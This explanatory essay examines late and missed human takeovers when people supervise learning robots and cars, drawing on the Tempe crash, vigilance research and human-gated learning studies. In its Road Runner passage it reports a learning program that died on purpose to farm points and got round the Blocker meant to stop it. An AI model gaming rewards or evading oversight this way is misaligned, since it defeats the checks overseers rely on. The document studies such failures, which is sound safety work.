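On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automation was driving, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, combines the car's data with video of the operator, which gives an unusually precise record of a late takeover.

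| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 s | The system first detects the pedestrian |
| 1.2 s | The system recognises an imminent collision and suppresses its planned motion |
| About 1 s | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.2 s | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 s | The operator begins to steer |

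The operator began to steer about one second after she looked up, a normal response time and slightly quicker than Koppa's median of 1.18 seconds for surprised drivers braking. But when she looked up, the car was about 17 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at about 17 m/s. Stopping from that speed at 6 m/s² takes about 25 metres, so even an instant response would only have reduced the impact. To stop in time with Koppa's median response time and the same braking, she would have had to notice the pedestrian roughly 3 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

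The crash came after nearly 39 minutes on public roads, about as long as Greenlee's simulated drive, but the video doesn't support vigilance decrement very well as an explanation. While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came over 23 minutes before the crash, on the same section of road. According to her phone records, she was streaming a television show. The NTSB ruled out fatigue and described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times with the automation driving, and Uber's test cars had travelled it about 50,000 times.

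A request can help an operator take over quickly. On the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the operator that it was switching off, and she took control 3 seconds later.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked the videos of the remaining operator. Its system also turned off the car's built-in collision warning and emergency braking whenever the automation was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the automatic braking alone would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

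The crash shows that a trained supervisor with a clear duty to watch can miss a hazard that develops over several seconds. The NTSB investigated the trip because somebody died, so the case can't show how often this happens. It is also weak evidence about supervisors who put their phones away. The operator's job was to keep a mostly competent car safe, whereas someone training a robot has to correct it regularly, especially early in training.

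### Several robots at once

One person who watches several robots has to look away from each of them. Suppose the supervisor looks at each robot in turn for 2 seconds and takes half a second to switch. With two robots, each goes unwatched for 3 seconds out of every 5, and the formula for looking away gives a 20% chance that an error waits more than 2 seconds. With four robots, each goes unwatched for 8 seconds out of every 10, and the chance is 60%. The supervisor will notice some errors sooner through peripheral vision, but half a second for switching is probably optimistic, because they also have to work out what the robot is doing before judging whether it is going wrong.

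A takeover adds a longer delay, since the supervisor can't watch the other robots properly while driving one. If each of four robots makes an error every five minutes on average and a takeover lasts 20 seconds, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the other three makes an error during it.

Four robots produce four times as many errors as one, so the supervisor has less idle time and more reason to expect the next error. It isn't clear whether this helps. The National Academies Press chapter describes an experiment in which people watched three displays and their performance declined from the first signal. In other experiments, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and their performance hardly declined, but they missed signals throughout. A supervisor's performance can therefore be steady but poor. The chapter adds that when signals can appear in several places,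 people concentrate on the places where signals are most likely. If the robots were at different stages of training, the best one would get the least attention.

### Supervisors who intervene often

Attention doesn't always decline. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which people inspecting mammograms for signs of cancer did not become less sensitive to them over time, possibly because so much depended on the result. They also cite evidence that people do better if they control the pace of the task. They discuss Peter Hancock's argument that experimenters create the decline themselves by making people watch something they have no reason to care about, but reply that similar failures occur in realistic driving, surveillance and military tasks.

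Practice can also help. In one experiment described in the National Academies Press chapter, people trained for several hundred trials until detection became automatic, and their performance then stayed stable. Robot supervisors may reach this stage for familiar errors, such as a dropped object, but are less likely to when the robot's errors change after every round of training.

Many robot errors also stay visible for longer than the skips of Mackworth's clock. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when the signal persists. If a supervisor's attention lapses for five seconds, a stalled robot will still be stalled afterwards. But if the arm is moving towards a glass, the error will still be visible after it is too late to correct.

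Takeovers may help keep a supervisor alert. Each one interrupts the watching, requires a decision and gives immediate feedback through the controls. If they work like the 30-second interruptions that Klein and Feltmate describe, the attention of a supervisor who steps in every few minutes could decline much less than that of Greenlee's participants. Nobody seems to have tested this with a learning robot. Any benefit would shrink as training succeeds, because a supervisor who took over every five minutes in the first round may go half an hour without touching the controls in a later one.

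## Late and missed takeovers in human-gated experiments

Late and missed takeovers should show up in robot-learning experiments as collisions while a supervisor is watching. To measure how often they occur, researchers have to count unsafe events during training, separately from any tests of the finished policy. The original HG-DAgger paper gives collision figures only for policies driving alone.

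### HG-DAgger's road test

Kelly and colleagues trained and tested their policies on a real car with a simulated road and simulated parked cars, while a safety driver monitored it. A second person, the supervisor, could see the simulated obstacles and had a separate steering wheel and pedals. If the supervisor took over too late, the real car would drive through the empty space where the simulated car stood. This setup was sensible, but it removed the consequences of a late takeover and possibly some of the supervisor's motivation to be quick.

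Every method started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 of the expert's actions, and added about 2,000 more actions in each of five rounds. Each finished policy then drove through five random arrangements of obstacles without help. The cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. Judging by the collision rates, the first two policies drove only about a kilometre each. If the HG-DAgger policy drove as far and its true average were one collision per kilometre, it would still have a 37% chance of finishing without one. Kelly and colleagues say the small amount of data limits the result's statistical significance.

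Even with much more data, these figures would only describe how the learner drives alone. Kelly and colleagues do not report how many collisions occurred during the supervised training runs, although the obstacles were simulated and the software could easily have counted collisions. They also had to halt some tests because pedestrians or other vehicles entered the area, but there is no record of how quickly anyone noticed these real hazards.

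The takeovers did provide one safety measurement. Each time the expert took over, the software recorded the learner's "doubt", or how much several networks trained on the same task disagreed about what to do. The average doubt over the last quarter of takeovers became a threshold, and states below it formed the estimated permitted set. In simulation, the learner had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started inside this set and 7.5 when it started outside. Every run began with obstacles less than 8 metres ahead, so these rates are higher than in ordinary driving.

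The threshold therefore separates safer states from riskier ones, but it also includes the expert's delay. The software records doubt when the expert takes control, which may be half a second or more after the error became visible. If doubt grows as the car drifts into unfamiliar states, a slower expert will produce a higher threshold, so more states will fall inside the estimated permitted set and look safe.

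### Blocking actions in a slowed-down game

Saunders and colleagues avoided most of the reaction-time problem by letting the supervisor judge each action before it happened. At every step, the learning program proposed a move in an Atari game, and the person either let it through or replaced it with a safe one. The program received a penalty for each blocked move. Two of the researchers supervised for 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down to give them time.

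The person's decisions were then used to train a second program, the Blocker, to imitate them. Once the Blocker did well on decisions it hadn't seen in training, it replaced the person, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours. Saunders and colleagues preferred needless blocks to missed catastrophes, so they set the Blocker to stop even slightly suspicious moves.

The catastrophes in these experiments were invented, since nothing in an Atari game is really dangerous. In Pong, a catastrophe was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the player's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level. The learning programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game when they had no oversight. Oversight prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders and reduced deaths in Road Runner from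 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

This fiftyfold reduction still leaves one death in every 10,000 frames. We also can't judge from it how well the people did, because most of the play took place under the Blocker, and Saunders and colleagues give no separate count for the hours when a person was watching. The people presumably missed nothing in the other two games, where the total was zero, but they may have missed some deaths in Road Runner.

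Road Runner provides some evidence of mistakes. The first Blocker for the game worked well until about 16 million frames into training, when the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The learning program had learned that dying at the right moment let it repeat the first level and earn more points than it could on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of dying, so the program went to the top right corner of the screen and stayed there until the Coyote killed it.

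Saunders and colleagues then checked the 20,000 labelled frames they had used to train the Blocker and spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes. After retraining, the average death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, whereas the first Blocker had only cut it from 0.005 to 0.002. They don't say how many labels were wrong or in which direction. Some may have been needless blocks, and others may have been missed interventions, where the person let a dangerous move through. Two researchers made these errors even though they had defined the catastrophes themselves and were watching a slowed-down game.

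In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds on average to process each observation. An Atari console shows 60 frames a second, so if the program chose a move every four frames (the setting for Space Invaders), normal play would allow only 0.07 seconds per move. The game would have to run at about a twelfth of its normal speed. A robot that receives ten commands a second would have to run at an eighth of its speed to give a person the same time for each command. An arm moving slowly over a table could probably be slowed that much, but a drone or a car in traffic couldn't.

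### The labour of watching for rare errors

Saunders and colleagues also estimated how long a person would have to watch to collect enough examples for the Blocker. If the person needs t seconds per observation, one observation in ρ is a catastrophe, and the Blocker needs N examples of catastrophes, the time is

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours of watching. This was manageable because the program was a beginner and attempted catastrophes often. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid most of them, and ρ had risen to about 100,000. Collecting 120 examples from the program at that stage would take 110 days of continuous watching.

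By the same numbers, a supervisor who spends 0.8 seconds on each observation would see one attempted catastrophe in every 22 hours of watching. Mackworth's participants lost accuracy within half an hour, even though their signals came far more often. The estimate also assumes that t, the time per observation, stays at 0.8 seconds, which seems optimistic for someone who hasn't seen a dangerous move since the previous day.

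The supervisor can't safely stop watching at that point either. A program that had already mastered Pong still attempted a catastrophe about once in every 80 games. The rate fell to about one in 330 when the researchers stopped the program from learning, and to zero when they also removed the randomness from its choices. They conclude that once the program stopped experiencing catastrophes, further training gradually erased what it had learned about them. This happened with one type of learning program in one simple game, and a robot policy that keeps training on old takeovers may forget less. But the result is a reason not to treat a long stretch without errors as proof that the learner is safe.

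Human oversight could take much more labour in games where dangerous situations take longer to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player can die by walking off ledges in many different rooms, and a learning program might need 100 million frames to reach them all. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing this would take a person at least a year. At 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years.

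### Crashes during supervised driving in simulation

Driving simulators let researchers count crashes under live supervision without endangering anyone. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) introduced HACO in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*. In this method, the learner explores by itself and learns to avoid actions that make the supervisor take over. The supervisor sat with their hands on a steering wheel and pressed a paddle beside it to take control. In three training runs of 30,000 steps each, the supervisor drove for an average of 8,316 steps per run, and the simulator recorded an average of 30 safety violations.

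Three years later, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) used the same simulator in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* to test a related method, which assigns high values to the supervisor's actions and low values to the learner's rejected ones. They recruited five students with driving licences and experience of video games. Each student had to complete at least ten successful practice drives, and no experiment lasted longer than an hour. The researchers also recorded crashes when a person drove without a learner, which gives a baseline.

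The table compares the two studies. SAC and TD3 are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms that trained without a supervisor. IWR is a variant of human-gated imitation learning that gives takeovers extra weight in training. The success rates are for the finished policies driving alone, except in the row for the person.

| Training method | Study | Steps | Violations | Violations per 1,000 steps | Success rate |
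|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no supervisor | Li and colleagues | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 2.8 | 82% |
| HACO | Li and colleagues | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 83% |
| HG-DAgger | Li and colleagues | 50,000 | 38 | 0.8 | 4% |
| IWR | Li and colleagues | 50,000 | 77 | 1.5 | 64% |
| TD3, no supervisor | Peng and colleagues | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 1.7 | 70% |
| Person driving alone | Peng and colleagues | 30,000 | 39 | 1.3 | 97% |
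| HG-DAgger | Peng and colleagues | 51,000 | 56 | 1.1 | 4.5% |
| IWR | Peng and colleagues | 45,000 | 52 | 1.2 | 47% |
| HACO | Peng and colleagues | 40,000 | 130 | 3.3 | 14% |
| Proxy value propagation | Peng and colleagues | 40,000 | 77 | 1.9 | 86% |

Li and colleagues describe HACO's total violations as two orders of magnitude better than those of the algorithms without a supervisor. That is roughly right for SAC, which had 2,768 violations to HACO's 30, but SAC trained for 33 times as many steps. Its violation rate per step was less than three times HACO's. In the second study, proxy value propagation had slightly more violations per step than TD3, which had no supervisor.

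The supervisors may still have been useful, since supervised learners reached a similar level of skill with far fewer crashes in total, which matters to anyone who has to pay for them. Learners also crash more early in training, and TD3's average covers a million steps, most of them after its worst period. A fairer baseline would be the number of violations by an unsupervised learner in its first 30,000 or 40,000 steps, which the tables don't give. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the benefit comes from timely takeovers and how much from shorter training.

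The violations aren't necessarily separate crashes, either. Peng and colleagues describe the total as the number of crashes, but according to their appendix, the simulator adds one for every time step of contact. At ten steps a second, a car that scrapes along an obstacle for half a second would add five violations. HACO's 30 violations in about 50 minutes average one every 100 seconds, but there may have been far fewer crashes.

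HG-DAgger's low rates are also misleading. A supervisor can keep crashes low by hardly letting the learner drive. In the second study, the person drove for 76% of HG-DAgger's steps, and the resulting policy almost never reached its destination. In the first study, HG-DAgger's total includes 30,000 steps of demonstrations that a person recorded before supervision began. If all 38 violations happened in the remaining 20,000 steps, the rate under supervision was 1.9 per 1,000 steps, more than twice the figure in the table.

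HACO had more than three times as many violations per step in the second study, and its success rate was 14% instead of 83%. The supervisors in that study used a keyboard instead of a steering wheel. They were also different people, and Peng and colleagues repeated the older methods a few times at most, so chance could explain some of the gap.

The learner's behaviour probably also affects whether supervisors take over in time. HACO chooses its actions partly at random. When Peng and colleagues added randomness to their own method, proxy value propagation, participants reported that the car often swerved from side to side, which made it hard to respond when it suddenly headed for the roadside. When a car is always swerving slightly, the supervisor has little warning of a real error. In a questionnaire where 5 meant least stressful, participants rated HACO 2.3 and proxy value propagation 4.7.

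### Who was driving at the moment of the crash

These totals may include errors the supervisor missed, errors they responded to too late, and crashes they caused by driving badly after taking over in time. The baseline rate for a person driving alone, 1.3 violations per 1,000 steps, allows a rough estimate of the last kind. With proxy value propagation, people drove for 14,600 of the 40,000 steps, so their own mistakes would account for about 19 of the 77 violations. That leaves about 58 in the 25,400 steps when the learner was driving, or 2.3 per 1,000.

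If this estimate is right, most of the violations happened because nobody had taken over yet. But people take over when the situation is already difficult, so they probably crash more often during rescues than in ordinary driving. Late takeovers also confuse the count, because a supervisor who takes control a fifth of a second before impact is driving during a crash that the learner caused. The software stored who was in control at every step, so researchers could report how many crashes happened within a second or two after a takeover, which would measure lateness much better.

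The same difficulty affects the mathematical guarantee that Li and colleagues give for HACO. They derive an upper bound on V, the expected number of unsafe actions during training, with later ones counting for less:

$$V \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\epsilon + \kappa + \frac{\gamma\epsilon^2}{1-\gamma}K'\right]$$

Here ε is the supervisor's rate of unsafe actions while driving, κ is the rate at which they fail to stop the learner's unsafe actions, and K′ measures how wide a range of actions they tolerate. The discount factor γ, which makes later actions count for less, was 0.99 in the experiments. If ε and κ are both 0.001 and K′ is 4, the bound is about 0.24. If the supervisor misses unsafe actions ten times as often, so that κ is 0.01, the bound rises nearly fivefold to about 1.1, which is a considerably weaker guarantee.

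The proof accounts for missed interventions but doesn't properly account for late ones. It requires the supervisor's rate of unsafe actions to be small in every state. If "unsafe" means an actual collision, this assumption fails just before an unavoidable crash, because every action then leads to a collision and the rate is 1. If "unsafe" instead includes any action that takes the car into the region where a collision is inevitable, the supervisor has to recognise and replace that action before it happens. Saunders and colleagues made this possible by slowing the game down, but someone supervising a car at ten steps a second can't react in time. The guarantee is mathematically sound, but it applies only to a supervisor who anticipates every unsafe action or has no reaction time.

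Simulated supervisors often have no reaction time. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) tested a successor to proxy value propagation partly with real people and partly with trained networks as supervisors. In the driving task, the network took over whenever the car was predicted to crash or leave the road within the next second, or was moving too slowly. Real people are expensive and inconsistent, so networks make it easier to compare learning algorithms. But these runs can't show whether a person would have taken over in time.

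In the experiment with real people, the method reached a 76% success rate after 10,000 steps, which took 12 minutes. Cai and colleagues plot the safety cost during a training run, but their main comparison of methods lists only how much human data each method used and how well the finished policies drove. Readers therefore can't compare crashes during training with the totals in the two earlier studies.

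### Robot arms and the intervention ratio

Some experiments with real robots don't report the safety cost, even in a plot. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, trained two kinds of robot arm on eight tasks, including inserting a USB plug, closing a bin and hanging a decorative knot on a hook. A person could correct the arm through a control device that moved in step with it. Zhao and colleagues report the success rate, the length of each attempt, and the intervention ratio, the share of steps in which the person was in control. They don't say whether there were any collisions, damage or emergency stops.

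The intervention ratio can't replace those counts. Suppose that an attempt lasts 100 steps and the arm makes one error. A supervisor who responds at once might need 20 steps to correct it, for a ratio of 20%. A late response might take 40 steps, or 40%, because the arm has gone further off course. If the supervisor doesn't notice the error, the ratio is zero, the same as if the arm had made no error. A falling ratio can therefore mean that the learner is improving or that the supervisor is paying less attention. Zhao and colleagues also found that success rose in attempts without human help, which suggests that the learner improved but doesn't show what happened in the failed attempts.

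Zhao and colleagues' instructions to the supervisors make the ratio even harder to interpret, because a takeover that looks late may have followed them. After completing the first three to five attempts themselves, supervisors were supposed to leave the robot alone when it first went badly off course and let it explore until time ran out. If it made the same mistake twice in the same place, they were to step in earlier on the next attempt, and after five failures in a row, they were to do the whole task themselves. The researchers found that intervening at every small mistake made the policy too dependent on help, and they admit that nobody could follow the procedure strictly.

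This is reasonable when the worst outcome is a wasted attempt. The researchers also kept each arm inside a virtual box, which for the USB task measured about 7 by 11 by 13 centimetres. The box limited the gripper's position but not its rotation, and it had to contain the objects being handled. It could stop the arm from reaching a person across the room, but not from pressing a plug into its socket at the wrong angle. The supervisor still had to prevent such damage, and the published results don't show how often supervisors succeeded.

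One paper can't show how common this gap in reporting is. A lab could go months without seeing serious damage, but minor contacts and near misses would provide enough cases to estimate how close supervisors usually come to being late. There may be good reasons for leaving them out, since a gripper that bumps the table ten times an hour without breaking anything may not seem worth mentioning.

Road testing has better records of individual cases, such as the NTSB's timeline of the Tempe crash and Google's simulated replays of its test drivers' takeovers. A robotics lab with a simulator could do the same by resetting the simulator to the moment the supervisor took control and letting the learner continue. It could then rerun each takeover with the correction starting a quarter or half a second later, and count how many successful rescues would have failed.

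## What late takeovers do to the learned policy

A takeover can come in time to save the robot but too late to teach the learner much. Suppose a learner is driving at 5 metres per second in the middle of the lane and points the car 2 degrees to the right of the lane's direction. The car drifts sideways at about 17 centimetres per second. If the lane is 3 metres wide and the car 1.5 metres, as in the experiments by Kelly and colleagues, the car reaches the edge of the lane after a little over four seconds, or 43 steps at ten steps a second.

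A supervisor who takes over after one second, at 17 centimetres off centre, only has to steer gently left, and HG-DAgger stores that correction. A supervisor who takes over after four seconds, at 70 centimetres off centre, has to swerve. HG-DAgger records only while the supervisor is in control, so it stores the swerve but nothing from the 40 steps before it.

The car passes through the same positions on its way back to the middle, but with a different heading. When it was 40 centimetres off centre during the drift, it pointed right and needed to steer left. At the same distance on the way back, it points left, and the supervisor is about to straighten it by steering right. The learner observes the car's heading, so it could tell these situations apart, but it has no example of a correction during the drift. The trained policy may therefore drift to the edge, swerve back and drift again.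 *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes the risk as learning to correct mistakes instead of learning to avoid them.

More rounds of training don't necessarily solve this. If the supervisor keeps waiting until the car is near the edge of the road, each round just adds more swerves to the data. Zhu and colleagues point out that the learner will keep needing burdensome interventions until some come early enough to show how to prevent the original error. Late takeovers still have some value, since a policy may reach the edge for another reason. Zhu and colleagues considered whether delay might help by acting as noise that makes the policy more robust, but in their experiments it did more harm than good.

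Late corrections may also be worse. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how many steps a robot would need to finish its task after a person's action, compared with how many it would need after the best action from the same state. The ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations. A bad starting position doesn't raise the ratio by itself, because the best action starts from there too, but people may find it harder to choose well from an awkward position. This is a guess, since the study didn't compare early and late takeovers.

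### A safety threshold that includes the delay

Late takeovers also raise HG-DAgger's doubt threshold, below which it counts a state as safe, because the software records doubt at the takeover and not at the error. If $C_t$ is the covariance matrix of the actions that the learner's networks propose, the doubt is

$$d_t = \|\text{diag}(C_t)\|_2$$

which is large when the networks disagree. After N takeovers, the threshold τ is the average doubt over the last quarter of them:

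$$\tau = \frac{4}{N}\sum_{i > 3N/4} d_i$$

Suppose doubt is 0.2 when the car leaves the truly safe region and rises by 0.2 every second. If the supervisor always takes over after half a second, τ is 0.3, and the estimated permitted set extends half a second too far. If two takeovers in ten come after 3 seconds instead, doubt is 0.8 at each of them, and τ rises to 0.4. Using the median instead of the mean would keep τ at 0.3, but to remove the error from the usual half-second delay, the software would have to use the doubt from shortly before the takeover.

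Kelly and colleagues use the last quarter of takeovers because the learner most resembles the finished policy by then. But errors are also rarest then, and the supervisor is probably least alert, so the delay in taking over may be longest.

The bias follows from how the algorithm calculates τ, but nobody seems to have measured it. In tests on 40 obstacle layouts, Kelly and colleagues found that their threshold was close to the best value for separating free road from occupied space, which suggests that their expert's delay did little damage. However, free road includes some states from which a crash is already certain, so a threshold that was slightly too high could still have done well in this test. The margin for error may be small, because raising τ by a fairly small factor made dangerous areas look safe.

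Late takeovers could also distort the doubt itself, which measures how unfamiliar a state is, not how dangerous. After training on many swerves away from the edge of the road, the networks may output similar actions there. Doubt at the edge would then be low, and the estimated permitted set could include the edge while leaving out parts of the drift that led to it. Kelly and colleagues suggest using doubt in future to decide when a trained policy should give way to a more cautious controller. Both distortions would make that switch happen too late.

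### The cost of delay in simulation

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of delay on Humanoid, a simulated human-shaped robot. They trained HG-DAgger on three equal-sized sets of expert data. The policy's average reward was 4,165 with low delay, 3,714 with average delay, and 3,343 with high delay. From low to high delay, the reward fell by about 20% and the termination figure roughly tripled, from 2.14 to 6.69.

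Humanoid is too difficult for people to control, so a trained expert policy made the corrections and an oracle decided when to take over. The oracle followed Zhu and colleagues' accumulated-error rule, taking over once recent errors added up to more than a threshold. The error at each step was the squared difference between the learner's action and the expert's. "High delay" therefore means a high tolerance for error, not a number of seconds. A higher tolerance delays takeovers, but it also means some small errors never lead to one, so the three datasets differ in more than timing.

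We can't tell from the experiment how much harm a half-second delay does, but it is still good evidence that the timing of takeovers matters when the amount of data is the same. Zhu and colleagues say that every method gets close to the expert's performance with more interventions to learn from, so delay may mostly slow learning down in this task.

### Learning from how late the takeover was

Zhu and colleagues then tried to make use of the delay. Their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), asks the expert to rate each takeover on a four-level scale:

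1. The learner made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly.
2. The learner made a significant mistake that would lead to a crash within 10 steps, slowed down a lot, or missed a clear chance to complete the task.
3. The run would have ended without immediate intervention.
4. The learner had already crashed, or the expert took control but couldn't save the run.

The scale is coarse because people are often bad at estimating exact values. Level 4 includes the takeovers that came too late to prevent a crash, but Zhu and colleagues don't say how many takeovers received each rating.

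The ratings let the method compare segments of driving without knowing exactly when an error began. The trigger implies that a segment i that ended in a takeover at level $\alpha_i$ had a total cost above $\alpha_i$, and that a segment j that the expert supervised at level $\alpha_j$ without taking over had a total cost of at most $\alpha_j$. If $\alpha_i \ge \alpha_j$, segment i was therefore worse. If the takeover came at level 1 and the other segment was supervised at level 3, either could have been worse, so the method does not compare them.

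A network then learns a cost c for each state and action. If $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the totals it predicts for the two segments, it treats the probability that segment i was worse as

$$P(i \text{ worse than } j) = \frac{e^{C_i}}{e^{C_i}+e^{C_j}}$$

Totals of 3 and 1, for example, give a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the costs until these probabilities fit the comparisons. Normal lane-keeping appears in segments with and without takeovers, so it can't explain the difference between them. Drifting towards the edge appears mostly in segments that ended in a takeover, so training gives it a high cost.

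Comparisons alone don't constrain the costs well. Zhu and colleagues therefore also add random noise to the expert's actions and train the network to predict a cost equal to the size of the noise. They then train the policy to imitate the expert where expert actions are available, and to choose low-cost actions everywhere. This gives the learner a training signal for the 40 steps of drift that HG-DAgger does not use.

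Human experts supervised three simulated driving tasks. The table compares the resulting policies with HG-DAgger and with Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), an earlier method that treats a fixed stretch before each takeover as suspect. A run ends when the car crashes, leaves the road or drives on the wrong side.

| Task and result | LfDI | HG-DAgger | EIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, runs terminated | 34% | 85% | 100% |
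| Highway, distance in simulator units | 928 | 510 | 130 |
| Roundabout, runs terminated | 24% | 36% | 30% |
| Roundabout, task completed | 72% | 61% | 61% |
| Intersection, runs terminated | 40% | 45% | 44% |
| Intersection, task completed | 51% | 52% | 48% |

Part of the large difference on Highway comes from extra data. LfDI also learned from runs without a supervisor, in which every crash automatically received a rating of 4. Without these runs, its termination rate was 50%, still well below HG-DAgger's 85%. Highway also had the most interventions, more than 2,200.

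On Intersection, completion rates barely differed. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because the other simulated cars often crash into each other and block the road, so even an expert can't always get through. The 5-percentage-point gap in termination is only slightly larger than one standard deviation.

The delays in these tasks were also partly deliberate. Zhu and colleagues gave the experts a target level of lateness and raised it as the policy improved, to imitate a supervisor who comes to trust the learner. The results therefore don't show how late an ordinary supervisor would be. They also didn't include a comparison with prompt human takeovers, so learning from the unsupervised steps may explain some of LfDI's advantage, whether or not the takeovers were late.

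When Zhu and colleagues used the target levels instead of the experts' own ratings, the termination rate on Highway rose from 34% to 58%. A team using this method would therefore depend on supervisors to admit when they were late.

### How far back to place the blame

Before LfDI, researchers had tried to learn from the driving that precedes a takeover. Korkmaz and Bıyık note that interactive methods usually ignore the steps without an intervention, although these steps also contain feedback. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues based EIL on this idea in 2020. In a driving task, EIL learned collision avoidance from scratch with about one minute of expert control.

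*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) explains how EIL labels the states in a run as good or bad. States without a takeover are good, except those shortly before one, which count as bad because people react late. The bad states continue until shortly before the supervisor hands back control, since a recovery also passes through undesirable states. Training encourages the good states and discourages the bad ones. For the drifting car, the learner finds out that the end of the drift was wrong, but not which way to steer.

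The pre-intervention window is the stretch of steps just before a takeover that the method treats as bad. If the supervisor takes over 12 steps after the first visible sign of an error and the window is 5 steps long, the method treats 7 steps of drifting as good driving. If the window is 30 steps long, it treats 18 steps of good driving as bad.

No fixed window length avoids both errors, because response times vary. With the illustrative distribution used earlier (a median of 1 second and a log-spread of 0.5) and ten steps per second, a one-second window misses an average of 2.8 bad steps per takeover and wrongly includes 1.5 good ones. A two-second window misses about 0.5 bad steps but wrongly includes 9 good ones. These figures assume that the robot's error began when it first became visible, but a small steering error could have begun earlier.

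Zhu and colleagues ran into this problem with EIL. They tried windows of 5 and 30 steps, and neither worked well when they labelled everything outside the window as good. Labelling everything inside the 30-step window as bad also failed, which suggests that the window contained both good and bad driving. The version in the table only labels states outside the 30-step window as good. On Highway, it drove faster than the other methods they compared and terminated every time. Zhu and colleagues think it had become too optimistic, because many states without a takeover were unsafe. However, this is their own adaptation of EIL, tested with deliberately late experts, so it is a poor measure of how EIL would do with prompt ones.

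A gentler approach is to give suspect steps less weight without treating them as bad. Teegavarapu and colleagues describe Sirius, a method that imitates both the supervisor's corrections and the robot's own behaviour, with different weights. If a weighting scheme gives almost no weight to a window before each takeover, making the window too long only wastes some good examples, while making it too short still lets the learner imitate its own mistakes.

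In *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020) tried to fill in the missing corrections by interpolating the expert's interventions back in time. To make the policy less sensitive to the expert's reaction time, they also split it into one part that sets near-term goals and another that chooses actions to reach them. For the drifting car, a correction made near the edge is much too strong for the start of the drift, so any method that extends it back in time also has to soften it.

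### Penalties and bonuses that land on the wrong steps

Reinforcement learning can penalize the actions leading up to a takeover without using a fixed time window. *RLIF* (2023) treats a takeover as a penalty, and the policy learns to avoid actions that lead to one. If the penalty shrinks by 3% with each step back in time, an action that makes a takeover inevitable ten steps later receives about 74% of the full penalty.

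A late takeover makes it harder to learn which behaviour caused it. The algorithm penalizes whatever the learner was doing when the supervisor stepped in, and by then the learner may have been steering back towards the middle. The algorithm can still learn that the drift was the cause, but it needs data from more runs. The simulated experts in *RLIF* don't test this well. One type intervenes with a fixed probability at each step when the learner's action is sufficiently worse than the expert's. If that probability is one half and the error persists, the average delay is only one step.

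Pronovost and colleagues tested longer delays by making a simulated expert intervene a fixed number of steps after an error. RLIF's performance deteriorated, which they attribute to the difficulty of assigning credit. Their own method, RIFT, was robust to the delay. It penalises takeovers too, but it also penalises changes from the starting policy $\pi_0$. At each step, the learner's reward is

$$-\phi(s,a) - \omega D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi_0(s)\right]$$

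where φ is the probability of an intervention, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and ω sets the importance of staying close to it.

The additional penalty helps because avoiding takeovers is only part of the task. In a simulated moon landing, the expert intervened if the lander descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, while RIFT learned to land. A late takeover also gives vague information, and the starting policy supplies some of the missing detail. This works only if the starting policy contains useful information about the task. When Pronovost and colleagues started from a policy trained only to avoid interventions, RIFT hardly changed that policy's success rate. They used no human supervisors, so it is unclear how well the method would work when delays vary from one takeover to the next.

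RLIF also did poorly when Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise two simulated tasks, failing to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. But a method without a takeover penalty also failed, so misplaced blame may not have been the reason.

Teegavarapu and colleagues cite work on TAMER, a method that learns to predict a person's rewards, as evidence that corrections can lag behind the robot's behaviour. If a team knew how quickly its supervisor usually responds, it could replace the fixed window with a gradual one, weighting the blame on each step by the chance that the step came after the first visible sign of the error. With the same illustrative distribution, that chance is 92% for a step half a second before the takeover, 50% at one second and 8% at two seconds. These weights would be wrong for a supervisor who saw the error at once but waited to see whether the robot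 would recover.

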